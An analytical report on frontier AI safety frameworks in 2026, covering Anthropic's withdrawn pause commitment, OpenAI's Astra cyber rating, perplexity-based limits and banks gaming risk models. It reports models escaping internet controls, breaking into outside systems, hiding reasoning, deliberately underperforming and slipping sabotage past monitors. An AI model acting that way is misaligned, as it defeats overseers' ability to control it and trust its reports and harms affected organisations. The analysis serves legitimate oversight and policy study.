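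In the 2025 policy's original calculation, Anthropic estimated that the computing power used to train leading models had grown 4.2-fold a year, that better algorithms had added a factor of 2.8, and that improvements after training had added a factor of 3. Multiplied together, these give about 35-fold growth a year in "effective" computing power. Two years of progress in one year is therefore 35 × 35, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000-fold. The factor of 3 was an "informal estimate". If it were 2, the threshold would fall to about 550-fold.

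The 2026 estimates use a different unit, comparing how fast Anthropic's models have improved on an index that combines many benchmarks. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the system-card estimates as a speed-up of at least 1.5 times for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, and about 1.7 times for Haiku 5.5, a smaller model.

In November METR published a higher figure after an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. METR found that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher than Haiku's because it includes unreleased models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and very tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

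Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own reading of its report, thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Whether it had depends on how one reads the threshold. A pace of 1.9 times the old rate is close to a doubling, and the interval extends well beyond that. But if only 80% of the extra speed is due to AI, AI alone brings the pace to about 1.7 times, with a range from 1.4 to 2.4 if the 80% is exact. The baseline also matters, since progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, as METR noted. If the pace in 2018–2024 was 20% faster than in METR's comparison period, the 1.9 becomes about 1.6.

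Requiring that AI caused the doubling makes sense because the danger is a feedback loop in which better models build better models, and a doubling that came from hiring more researchers would not show such a loop. But the requirement also makes the finding depend on AI's share of the acceleration, which is the hardest number to measure. Anthropic could accept METR's estimate of the pace and still conclude that the model is below the threshold by attributing a little less of the acceleration to AI.

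Dropping AI R&D-4 is harder to justify as a response to tests that had become too easy. A model could now replace an entry-level researcher without reaching any threshold, as long as it didn't double the pace of progress. Anthropic dropped the affirmative case along with the threshold, although Williams and Freund note that it may include some of the same analysis in its new risk reports. The change spared Anthropic a difficult finding that it might soon have had to make, but no public evidence shows that a model had reached the old level when the company removed it.

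Anthropic's treatment of METR is evidence that the company was not simply evading its risk thresholds. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers, and let METR publish an estimate less favourable than those in the system cards. But it also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said that publishing this evidence could help other developers go faster, and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised a report on where Anthropic stands against its own policy.

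### What version 3.0 replaced

By then, crossing the research threshold required less of Anthropic. Under version 2.2, the company would have needed security against theft by states. Karnofsky thought it could not achieve this in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting its products so severely that the effect would be similar. Under version 3.0, Anthropic has to pursue the relevant goals in its own safety roadmap.

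Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic divided its old requirements into two lists. The first covers what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do, such as keeping the ASL-3 protections it already has. The second contains recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it will "strive to advance" but doesn't promise to follow alone.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
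|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards are not ready | Interim measures, or withdraw the model and pause training | No commitment to pause |
| Model can replace an entry-level researcher | ASL-3 security and an affirmative case | No threshold |
| Model doubles the pace of AI progress | At least ASL-4 security | Pursue roadmap goals |
| Security against theft by states | Required at the higher thresholds | Recommended for the industry |
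| Competitors lack similar safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own | Anthropic need not add stronger ones unless it has a clear lead |
| Cyber operations | Under assessment, with thresholds to follow | No mention |

Anthropic replaced the pause with two kinds of document. Every three to six months it publishes a risk report, which assesses the overall risk from its models and the marginal risk they add, and explains why it decided to proceed. The reports also cover models used only inside the company that pose significant extra risks. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment and other safety work that Anthropic calls "ambitious but achievable". Missing a goal would "reflect poorly" on the company but would carry no fixed penalty.

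The condition about competitors dates back to 2023, when Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The policy's second version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer reached a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Version 3.0 changed the default from strong safeguards to weaker ones, which Anthropic can keep unless rivals adopt stronger ones or it has a clear lead.

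Mowshowitz's second post on version 3.0 describes one change in the opposite direction. By his reading, Anthropic's security must now protect against insider threats, and the company recommends that the whole industry protect against insiders, including the chief executive.

### The case for dropping the pause

Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0. He argues that if Anthropic paused alone, other companies would see an opportunity, and less careful developers would take the lead.

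He also thinks a pause would fail as a warning. The original idea assumed that a model would cross a clear line, after which the company could stop and persuade governments to act. He learned from Opus 4 that a company can lose the ability to prove a model is safe long before it can prove the model is dangerous. A company that paused between those two points would look alarmist, and might be less credible later when it had better evidence.

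Karnofsky also makes an argument about staff motivation. He credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to jailbreak for weapons work, because many departments had to cooperate on a difficult but achievable target. In his view, the ASL-4 goals had no such effect. Staff could either gamble on projects that would probably fail or make small improvements and hope the threshold was far away, and the threat of a pause distorted their risk assessments. He thinks people will write more candid reports if an unwelcome conclusion no longer has drastic consequences.

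He also answers the charge of convenient timing, saying that he had pushed for the change since February 2025 and thought that waiting until the last possible moment might encourage a race to the bottom among developers more than a principled revision would. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee quoted by Mowshowitz, said that staff were already discussing a similar policy in January 2025.

Williams and Freund were critical at first but became more favourable. They compare three options for Anthropic. It could have kept the commitment and paused, but then it would have fallen behind, and they had never expected it to pause. It could have kept the commitment and later used the competitor clause, which would have rewarded it for arguing that its models added little risk. The third option, which they think was best, was to drop the commitment openly and offer more information in return.

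They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release an unacceptably risky model. Releasing one in breach of a public promise would have caused an outcry and perhaps led regulators to intervene. Publishing a risk report that describes the danger as unacceptable and then justifies the release won't provoke the same reaction. Anthropic also writes the reports itself, and independent review is compulsory only for an extremely capable model whose report has major redactions. They think the company could have added firm promises that were easy to keep, such as a minimum budget for the roadmap or board approval before releasing models above a certain level.

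### The case against

Mowshowitz accepts that keeping the old policy might have been a mistake, but he objects that Anthropic benefited from a promise and then withdrew it. The policy always allowed revisions, but he quotes Oliver Habryka, a longstanding critic of AI companies, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. People decided whether to work for Anthropic or support it partly on that understanding. Thomas conceded that the company and many of its staff, including himself, had made the commitments sound more ironclad than they were, and called this poor judgement.

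This criticism also answers Karnofsky's complaint that people treated the policy as too sacred to change. Courts don't enforce voluntary promises, so public anger is the only penalty for breaking one. If Anthropic can avoid that penalty by explaining that circumstances have changed, people have less reason to trust its next promise. Mowshowitz therefore wants the company to call the contents of version 3.0 intentions. He still credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it needed to, which he considers more honest than quietly breaking the commitment later.

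He makes a narrower point about competitors that is harder to answer. The old clause applied when a rival had reached a dangerous level first, or was about to, so that Anthropic's own model would add little. Under version 3.0, Anthropic can reach that level first, in which case it can't assume that its model adds little to an existing danger. The exception for a clear lead limits this problem, but it depends on someone's judgment of what counts as clear.

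Chris Painter of METR worried instead that without the old thresholds, under which one event could force a halt, danger might rise gradually with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

Anthropic changed the consequence because of what the old one would have led to, which is part of gaming by revision. Karnofsky offers evidence that the old rule was flawed because it put pressure on the assessments it depended on. But this evidence is about how the company behaves under the rule, and doesn't show that the models are less dangerous than the old policy assumed or that weaker safeguards would keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 is best described as an openly withdrawn promise. Unlike JPMorgan's investors, readers could see what had changed and why, but people who had relied on the promise still lost it.

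In September 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". This is early evidence for Karnofsky's prediction that lighter consequences would make honest reporting easier. The evidence is modest, because the new rating was still low and, without a pause commitment, raising it had little consequence for the company.

### The missing cyber threshold

Anthropic gave no such explanation for dropping cyberattacks. In version 2.2, it had listed cyber operations as a capability that might need stronger safeguards and said it would set thresholds in a future version. It was unsure whether these would be necessary, partly because the same abilities help defenders. Version 3.0 sets no such thresholds and no longer mentions cyber operations. Williams and Freund speculate that Anthropic may have come to think such attacks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

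Anthropic had never set a threshold, so the removal didn't release any model from one, but it ended the company's stated plan to set one. The timing was poor. Two months later Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview, the model that completed a simulated attack on a company network in six of ten runs. In July 2026 the company disclosed that it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its models had broken into three real organisations. Anthropic can still discuss cyber risk in its reports and restrict access to a model, but its framework doesn't specify a level of cyber capability at which it must do so.

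### The pause of November 2026

In late November, nine months after Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company had suspended the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next model from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that he called the setbacks in launching models "costly delays". Anthropic had publicly listed its shares less than two weeks before the announcement, so it was also accountable to new investors.

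Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the training delay. Anthropic used the time to move technical staff to safety and security work and to build computing systems that better protect model weights. According to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*, Anthropic also fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems, and Amodei said he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January.

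The six-week pause is the best evidence that Anthropic's leaders will accept commercial losses for safety even when no rule forces them to. In April, Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if the company ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Whether six weeks counts as extended is debatable, but few people who read version 3.0 as permission to race would have predicted the pause.

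The pause is weaker evidence about the framework. Amodei presented it as a voluntary step, not as the result of a model crossing a threshold, so outsiders have no stated condition to check before it ends. In the same essay, quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, he wrote that Anthropic "would stop" if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. The old policy set a much lower bar for stopping, since it required Anthropic to stop when it couldn't show that its safeguards were adequate.

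Amodei also called for laws that would take some of these decisions away from developers. He proposed stronger risk assessment requirements that would cover models companies use only internally, and compulsory testing by government agencies or outside organisations.

The most specific new rule is a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a newly trained model to help develop later ones. The wait is meant to slow the feedback loop that the research threshold is supposed to detect. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days and said Anthropic might lengthen the wait over time. METR found that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, or roughly one every month or two. A 14-day wait takes up part of that interval, but with a 90-day wait, a model's successor would probably have finished training before the model could contribute to any research.

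## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the Astra models

When Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause in February 2026, OpenAI's rules still required it to halt development of a model with Critical capabilities. Six months later, OpenAI was testing Astra, a model that might have those capabilities. OpenAI did not change the definition of Critical to keep Astra below the threshold. But its framework didn't yet specify which safeguards a Critical model needed, so OpenAI had to define them after building Astra.

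### What version 2 changed

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it with version 2 in April 2025. The new version dropped the "low" and "medium" bands, which OpenAI said had played no part in how it ran its preparedness work. OpenAI also stopped judging safeguards by repeating its capability tests on the model with safeguards in place, an approach it now called flawed, and began assessing each safeguard separately.

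The larger change was in scope. Version 2 sets thresholds for only three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. A risk qualifies if it is plausible, measurable and severe, if the same harm was not possible with the tools of 2021, and if the harm would be immediate or irreversible. Severe means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

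OpenAI decided that persuasion didn't meet these criteria and left it to its ordinary usage policies. It moved several other risks to a list of "Research Categories", which have no High or Critical thresholds. These include nuclear and radiological weapons, which OpenAI said it could not fully study without classified information. They also include a model's ability to copy itself or act alone for long periods, for which OpenAI thought its threat models were immature. A rule that depends on tests can only cover testable risks, but requiring testability leaves some of the least understood dangers without a threshold.

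The changes probably weren't meant to free a particular model from restrictions. OpenAI wrote at the time that its most advanced models couldn't yet pose severe risks in areas like biology and cybersecurity, even without safeguards. OpenAI made this assessment itself and didn't mention persuasion.

### The competitor clause

Version 2 also introduced a clause about rivals, which the 2023 framework lacked. It applies if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI reasons that such a release raises the risk to the world and limits how much its own safeguards can reduce it. If it can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires, on three conditions:

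- The change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- OpenAI must "publicly acknowledge that we are making the adjustment".
- It must keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to support that claim.

By October 2025 thirteen organisations had published frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six considered their competitors' models in some way.

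| Framework | What a rival's model can change | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Required safeguards | Anthropic acknowledges the overall risk and presses the US government to act |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Required safeguards | The three conditions above |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Recommended security | The new model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security |
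| Meta, 2025 | Whether a model is rated critical | A model is critical only if the harm would not occur without "this particular model" |
| Microsoft, 2025 | The model's rating | Microsoft considers what a model adds to existing tools, including open-weights models |
| Amazon, 2025 | Possibly the model's rating | Amazon counts uplift beyond existing tools, which may include other models |

Anthropic has since replaced its clause with the weaker default in version 3.0 of its policy. OpenAI's clause has the strictest conditions of the six. It keeps a model classified as High or Critical whatever rivals do, so OpenAI has to explain why it is using weaker safeguards. At Meta, a rival's release can prevent a model from reaching the critical threshold at all, in which case Meta has no reduction in safeguards to announce.

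OpenAI's framework has a similar gap. Whenever the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including rivals' models and what is publicly known about their safeguards. The framework doesn't specify whether the three conditions apply to that judgement. In principle, the group could accept weaker safeguards because of a rival's model without OpenAI having to invoke the clause or announce anything.

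### How safeguards can weaken without a false estimate

Even if developers follow OpenAI's conditions exactly, risk creep can substantially increase total harm. Suppose criminals try to misuse each of four equally capable models 1,000 times a year. If three developers' safeguards stop 99%, 98% and 97% of attempts, and the fourth's stop 90%, then 160 attempts succeed each year.

The first three developers have adopted OpenAI's clause, and each considers a rise in total harm of less than 5% too small to be meaningful. They take turns loosening their safeguards, and each step raises the total by just under 5%. After 18 steps, each developer stops 91% of attempts, and 370 attempts succeed, more than twice as many as at the start.

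Every estimate was correct. Each developer announced its changes, and all three still have better safeguards than the fourth. The total doubled because each developer measured the increase from the level left by the previous step. If they had all measured from the original 160, the second step would have exceeded the limit. OpenAI's clause doesn't specify a starting point. The third condition stops the decline just above 90%, but if the fourth developer cuts its safeguards to 80%, the others can resume weakening theirs.

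The best argument for a competitor clause is that criminals might switch models. The example assumes they don't. If they all switched to the one with the weakest safeguards, 400 of the 4,000 attempts would succeed, however strong the other three developers' safeguards were.

Williams and colleagues doubt that attackers behave this way. Some won't know that the weaker model can help them, and others will find it hard to use. Attackers may also combine two models with different strengths and do more damage than with either alone. The argument is even weaker for loss of control, which doesn't depend on an attacker choosing between models. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%.

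A developer also needs to know how capable its rival's model is and how well the rival protects it. Public claims may exaggerate a model's abilities, and companies keep some safeguards confidential. A developer that wants to save money on safeguards has a reason to overestimate the rival model's capabilities and underestimate its protections. Williams and colleagues add that removing a safeguard carries a legal risk, because a company that once installed it can hardly tell a court that the danger was unforeseeable.

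### Astra reaches the Critical level

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical cyber level for Astra. Under version 2 a model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) repeats this definition from April 2025 almost word for word.

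OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, confirmed the rating. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that some of the answers had been in the model's training data, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

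OpenAI could have argued for a lower rating, because the definition refers to "many" critical systems and "all severity levels" and the published examples cover only a few systems. Instead, it interpreted the definition strictly and replaced a doubtful test with a cleaner one that still counted against the model. This is good evidence that OpenAI did not game the rating.

### What the Critical level required

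Under version 2, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. Version 2 contains no such standard. Its appendix gives examples only for High models, and OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models became Critical.

In August, OpenAI paused the Astra activities that didn't meet its new security controls and continued the rest. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for the latest models the company intended to release. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research and safety, said teams would have to wait as long as it took to meet the requirements,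 according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

Whether this satisfied the rule depends on when the rule took effect. If it applied only once OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September, the company had already defined new controls and didn't have to halt. If it applied from 7 August, OpenAI continued some Astra work while it was still defining those controls. Version 2 requires extra safeguards for a model that OpenAI forecasts will become Critical, but it doesn't specify whether development must stop. Anthropic's 2025 policy, by contrast, treated such uncertain cases as over the threshold.

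OpenAI drew up the following requirements in August, when the model already existed:

- Astra runs in more strictly isolated environments, and OpenAI encrypts saved copies of the model.
- Monitoring covers all use of Astra with tools, including the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.
- The model must pass alignment tests before staff can use it, and at first only some of them can.

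Version 2 mentioned isolation and monitoring as possible safeguards for High models but did not require both. A developer that writes the standard after building the model can choose one the model will meet. This is a weakness even if nobody abuses it, because outsiders can't compare the safeguards with anything OpenAI promised in advance.

The evidence suggests that OpenAI didn't simply choose what was convenient. It estimated that monitoring raised the computing cost of the work it covered by about 20%, and the new controls delayed its research. It also had evidence that its earlier approach was inadequate, because one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, in July. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI hadn't been monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the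 model could do.

### The release and its terms

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after confirming the rating. The company concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", the same condition that version 2 sets for High models. Neither *Path to Astra* nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, names the person who approved it. Under version 2, the decision belonged to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designated. The leadership also appoints the Safety Advisory Group's members and can decide without them. The board can reverse a decision.

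The standard version of Astra refuses advanced cyber tasks, such as writing code that demonstrates an attack, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. A small group of testers could use those abilities first, and OpenAI planned to extend access to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards can also mistake ordinary users' legitimate work for misuse and stop it.

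OpenAI's published evidence for these safeguards includes a test that used jailbreaks to seek forbidden cyber help. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Version 2 requires OpenAI to set an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, but *Path to Astra* gives the score without one, so readers can't tell whether 91.5% was high enough. The test also covers only the model's refusals, and OpenAI has further filters that may catch some of the requests Astra didn't refuse.

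Another test checked whether the models would attack the surrounding computer systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Six days after the release, OpenAI amended the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain how this test related to Astra's training. The company added that a lack of failures in tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable elsewhere.

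OpenAI's least reassuring finding was that Astra could control its chain of thought better than Sol and was less likely to write anything incriminating there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected and could sometimes get sabotage past them. Version 2 requires the case for a Critical model's safeguards to hold even if the model can undermine them. OpenAI replied mainly that Astra was less inclined than Sol to break restrictions. That argument depends on alignment tests, which are harder to trust when a model can hide its reasoning.

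*Path to Astra* doesn't invoke the competitor clause. OpenAI justified the release by its own safeguards, which is more demanding. The company applied its capability threshold honestly, at some disadvantage to itself, but left itself wide discretion over what reaching the threshold required.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI soon used that discretion to hold back a model. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters' summary of the story said the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

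This is better evidence of restraint than the Astra pauses, which ended in a release within a month. But outsiders learn little about the threshold from it, because Version 2 contains no pass mark for staying within scope. They can't tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short or check a later version against the same limit.

OpenAI had also just stopped most work on its strongest models because, on 20 September, a model in training got around the controls that kept it off the internet. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report by IT之家, says the halt in training and evaluation lasted 11 days.

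### The unfinished rewrite

On 18 August, between the first warning about Astra and the confirmed rating, OpenAI told reporters that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* attributes the rewrite to models approaching or crossing thresholds in a document that largely dated from 2023. OpenAI's own post was milder and promised to "evolve" the framework.

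OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of its Preparedness Framework by the end of November 2026. It therefore missed the update it had said it expected, but did not commit, to make before any model became Critical. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the existing framework as "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

A company that rewrites its thresholds just as its models reach them invites suspicion. But OpenAI rated Astra under the old text first, so when the new version appears, outsiders can compare that rating with the one Astra would get under the new text. If Astra would rate below Critical, OpenAI will have to explain what was wrong with the old definition. If Astra would still rate Critical but the rule to halt development is gone, OpenAI will have changed what a Critical rating requires it to do.

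OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes part of the company's newer process, which divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release. OpenAI conducts a safety review before each stage and, like Google DeepMind, uses safety cases. Reviewing a model before internal use makes sense, because the incidents of July and September both involved unreleased models.

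Decisions in this process may go to the Safety Advisory Group, but apparently they don't have to. If this applies to release decisions, the process is looser than in version 2 of the framework, under which the group reviews the reports for every deployment it covers.

### Perplexity as a shared limit

OpenAI's pauses helped its competitors. In a later statement, OpenAI complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards, and that its September pause had a "real competitive cost". It wanted common limits that would stop every developer at the same point. Such limits would also remove the usual argument for a competitor clause.

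On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure for such limits. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) quotes his post at length. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model works through text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. To score a model, a tester shows it text it hasn't seen in training and records the probability *p* that it gave to each token that actually came next. For a text of *N* tokens:

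log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × the sum of ln(*p*) over all tokens

Suppose a model gave the four tokens in a text probabilities of 90%, 50%, 50% and 10%. The log-perplexity is 0.95. Raising *e* to that power gives the perplexity, about 2.6, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.6 equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means better prediction.

Pachocki published OpenAI's scores on its main test set. The table also shows the typical probability of the correct token that each score implies, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities Pachocki associates with each level.

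| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 (a later model) | 47% | Answers to open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (not yet reached) | About 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki expects important new abilities in the last range but doesn't know what they will be, and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. This is the best argument for his proposal, because a capability threshold works only if someone has thought of the dangerous ability and written a test for it. A limit on perplexity would also stop a model whose dangers nobody had foreseen.

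Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considered perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. He quotes a commenter from METR who doubted that it was exactly the right basis for slowing development but preferred it to limits on computing power, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computers.

### What Pachocki concedes

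Pachocki himself lists several weaknesses of perplexity as a measure. Developers use different training data and test sets, and perplexity doesn't translate directly into performance on particular tasks. Nobody knows the lowest achievable score, because part of any text is unpredictable. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test would close 13% of the remaining gap if the lowest possible score were 0.3, but 38% if it were 0.6.

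Pachocki's most damaging concession is that chain-of-thought reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. Perplexity tracks pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. A developer could stop pretraining at the agreed limit and keep improving the model through reinforcement learning, and its perplexity might not reflect the improvement. This is presumably why Pachocki wants to base limits on "perplexity and other measurements". But the other measurements would decide many of the difficult cases, and they have the problems that perplexity was supposed to avoid.

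According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Google DeepMind researchers also objected that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate, and Microsoft's AI chief said that different companies' scores aren't directly comparable.

### How the choice of text could change the score

Developers normally want low perplexity. But if a shared limit barred them from going below 0.80, a developer near the limit would want a higher score and could get one without changing the model.

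The simplest way to avoid crossing the limit is to change the test text. Suppose a model has a log-perplexity of 0.5 on routine computer code, which is repetitive, and 1.3 on unfamiliar prose. On a test that is 70% code and 30% prose, it scores 0.74, which crosses the limit. On a test with equal amounts of each, it scores 0.90, and the developer can continue training. A developer could use either test honestly, and could defend the second as more representative of how people use language.

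Splitting the text into a different number of tokens also changes the score. If a model's total for a passage is 800 and its software splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, the average per token is 0.80. A model with the same total whose software splits the passage into 1,250 tokens averages 0.64, although it predicted the passage equally well. Scoring per character would remove this difference.

Training data is harder to control. OpenAI draws its test text from its internal code. The test files are not in the training data, but a model trained on similar OpenAI code would probably predict them better than an equally capable model from another company. A developer that knew what kind of text a shared test contained could make its model look less advanced than it was by leaving similar material out of training. Keeping the test text secret would help, but an outside organisation would have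 to hold it and run the test at a fixed stage of training.

Pachocki's proposal is not yet that detailed. He set no first limit and no date. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes, citing Reuters, that he didn't specify what developers must achieve before passing a limit, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. His one example of such a requirement was a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors. OpenAI likewise thinks the criteria for passing the first limit should focus on how well people can monitor a model. Its own tests found that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

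## How bank supervisors control changes to internal risk models

An outside body would have to set a common limit like the one Pachocki proposed and check every developer's score. Banks have worked under such limits since 1988, when the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, agreed on the first international minimum for bank capital. The Committee later let banks use their own models to calculate part of that minimum, starting with trading risk in 1996 and adding loan risk in 2007. Banks write the models, supply the inputs and benefit from low results, much as AI developers do. But banks have made so many loans that economists can measure how far the banks' estimates moved.

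### Why a lower estimate saves money

Under the standard approach, the simpler of the two methods for loans, a bank usually needs €8 million of capital for a €100 million loan to a company, however safe the company is. Under the internal ratings-based approach, the bank estimates the probability that the company will default within the next year, and a formula set by regulators converts this estimate into a capital requirement. If the estimate is 0.38% and everything else in the formula has its standard value, the loan needs about €4.9 million of capital. An estimate of 0.28% would reduce this to about €4.2 million, and the bank could use the difference to support another €17 million of similar loans.

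### Telling manipulation from honest error

A low estimate may simply be wrong, so researchers need something to compare it with. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses a good comparison from Germany, where 45 of the 1,603 banks studied adopted the internal approach. These banks moved their loans to it one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved the model for each. A company could therefore have a loan from one bank in an approved portfolio and a loan from another bank in a portfolio still awaiting approval. Both banks had to estimate the company's chance of default in the same year, but only the first bank's estimate affected its capital requirement.

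For the same company and year, banks' estimates of the probability of default were 22% to 29% lower when the estimates counted towards capital requirements, which lowered the requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%. The loans were no safer, since losses on them were similar or higher. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for the loans under the internal approach, an increase of 76%.

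Honest error is a poor explanation for this pattern. The financial crisis would have affected both banks' estimates for the same company, so it doesn't readily explain why they differed. The banks also charged at least as much interest on the loans with the low estimates, so they apparently didn't regard those loans as safer when setting prices. The underestimates were largest where banks gained most from them, for instance at banks short of capital. They were also larger under the advanced version of the approach, which lets banks estimate more of the inputs themselves.

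Yet the banks don't seem to have lowered their estimates for existing loans, whose default probabilities did not change significantly when they moved to the new approach. But estimates for loans made in the year after the reform understated defaults in 2009 by about 0.8 percentage points more than estimates for loans made in the year before it. Behn and colleagues write that their paper is not about explicit manipulation or fraud. They compare the effect to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for a particular result. A rule that requires supervisors to approve model changes won't catch estimates that become too low while the model stays the same.

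*The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (Mariathasan and Merrouche, 2014) covers more countries, but its comparison is weaker because it has no second estimate for the same borrower. At 115 banks in 21 OECD countries, the ratio of risk-weighted assets to total assets fell after supervisors approved the banks' models. The banks might have moved into safer assets, measured risk better, made honest modelling mistakes or manipulated the models. After allowing for the mix of assets, Mariathasan and Merrouche concluded that modelling choices and better measurement could not explain the whole fall. The fall was steepest at weakly capitalised banks, which had the most to gain. In a VoxEU column, *Capital adequacy and hidden risk*, they called their work only a first step towards distinguishing honest mistakes from manipulation.

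In the United States, *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compared fifteen very large banks' estimates of the probability of default on 14,870 syndicated loans, which several banks fund together. Members of a syndicate lend to the same borrower, so their estimates should be similar, but banks with less capital reported lower probabilities. The gap between a low-capital and a high-capital bank could reach one percentage point, enough to change a typical loan's risk-weighted assets by 33%.

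Plosser and Santos tested whether optimism could be an innocent explanation for this too, since optimistic banks may both hold less capital and expect fewer defaults. After they removed each bank's average tendency to estimate higher or lower risk than its peers, a bank's estimates still tended to be lower relative to other banks' when its own capital was lower. The default probabilities that low-capital banks reported also explained the interest rates they charged less well than high-capital banks' did. A bank that believed its low estimates would be expected to use them to set its rates.

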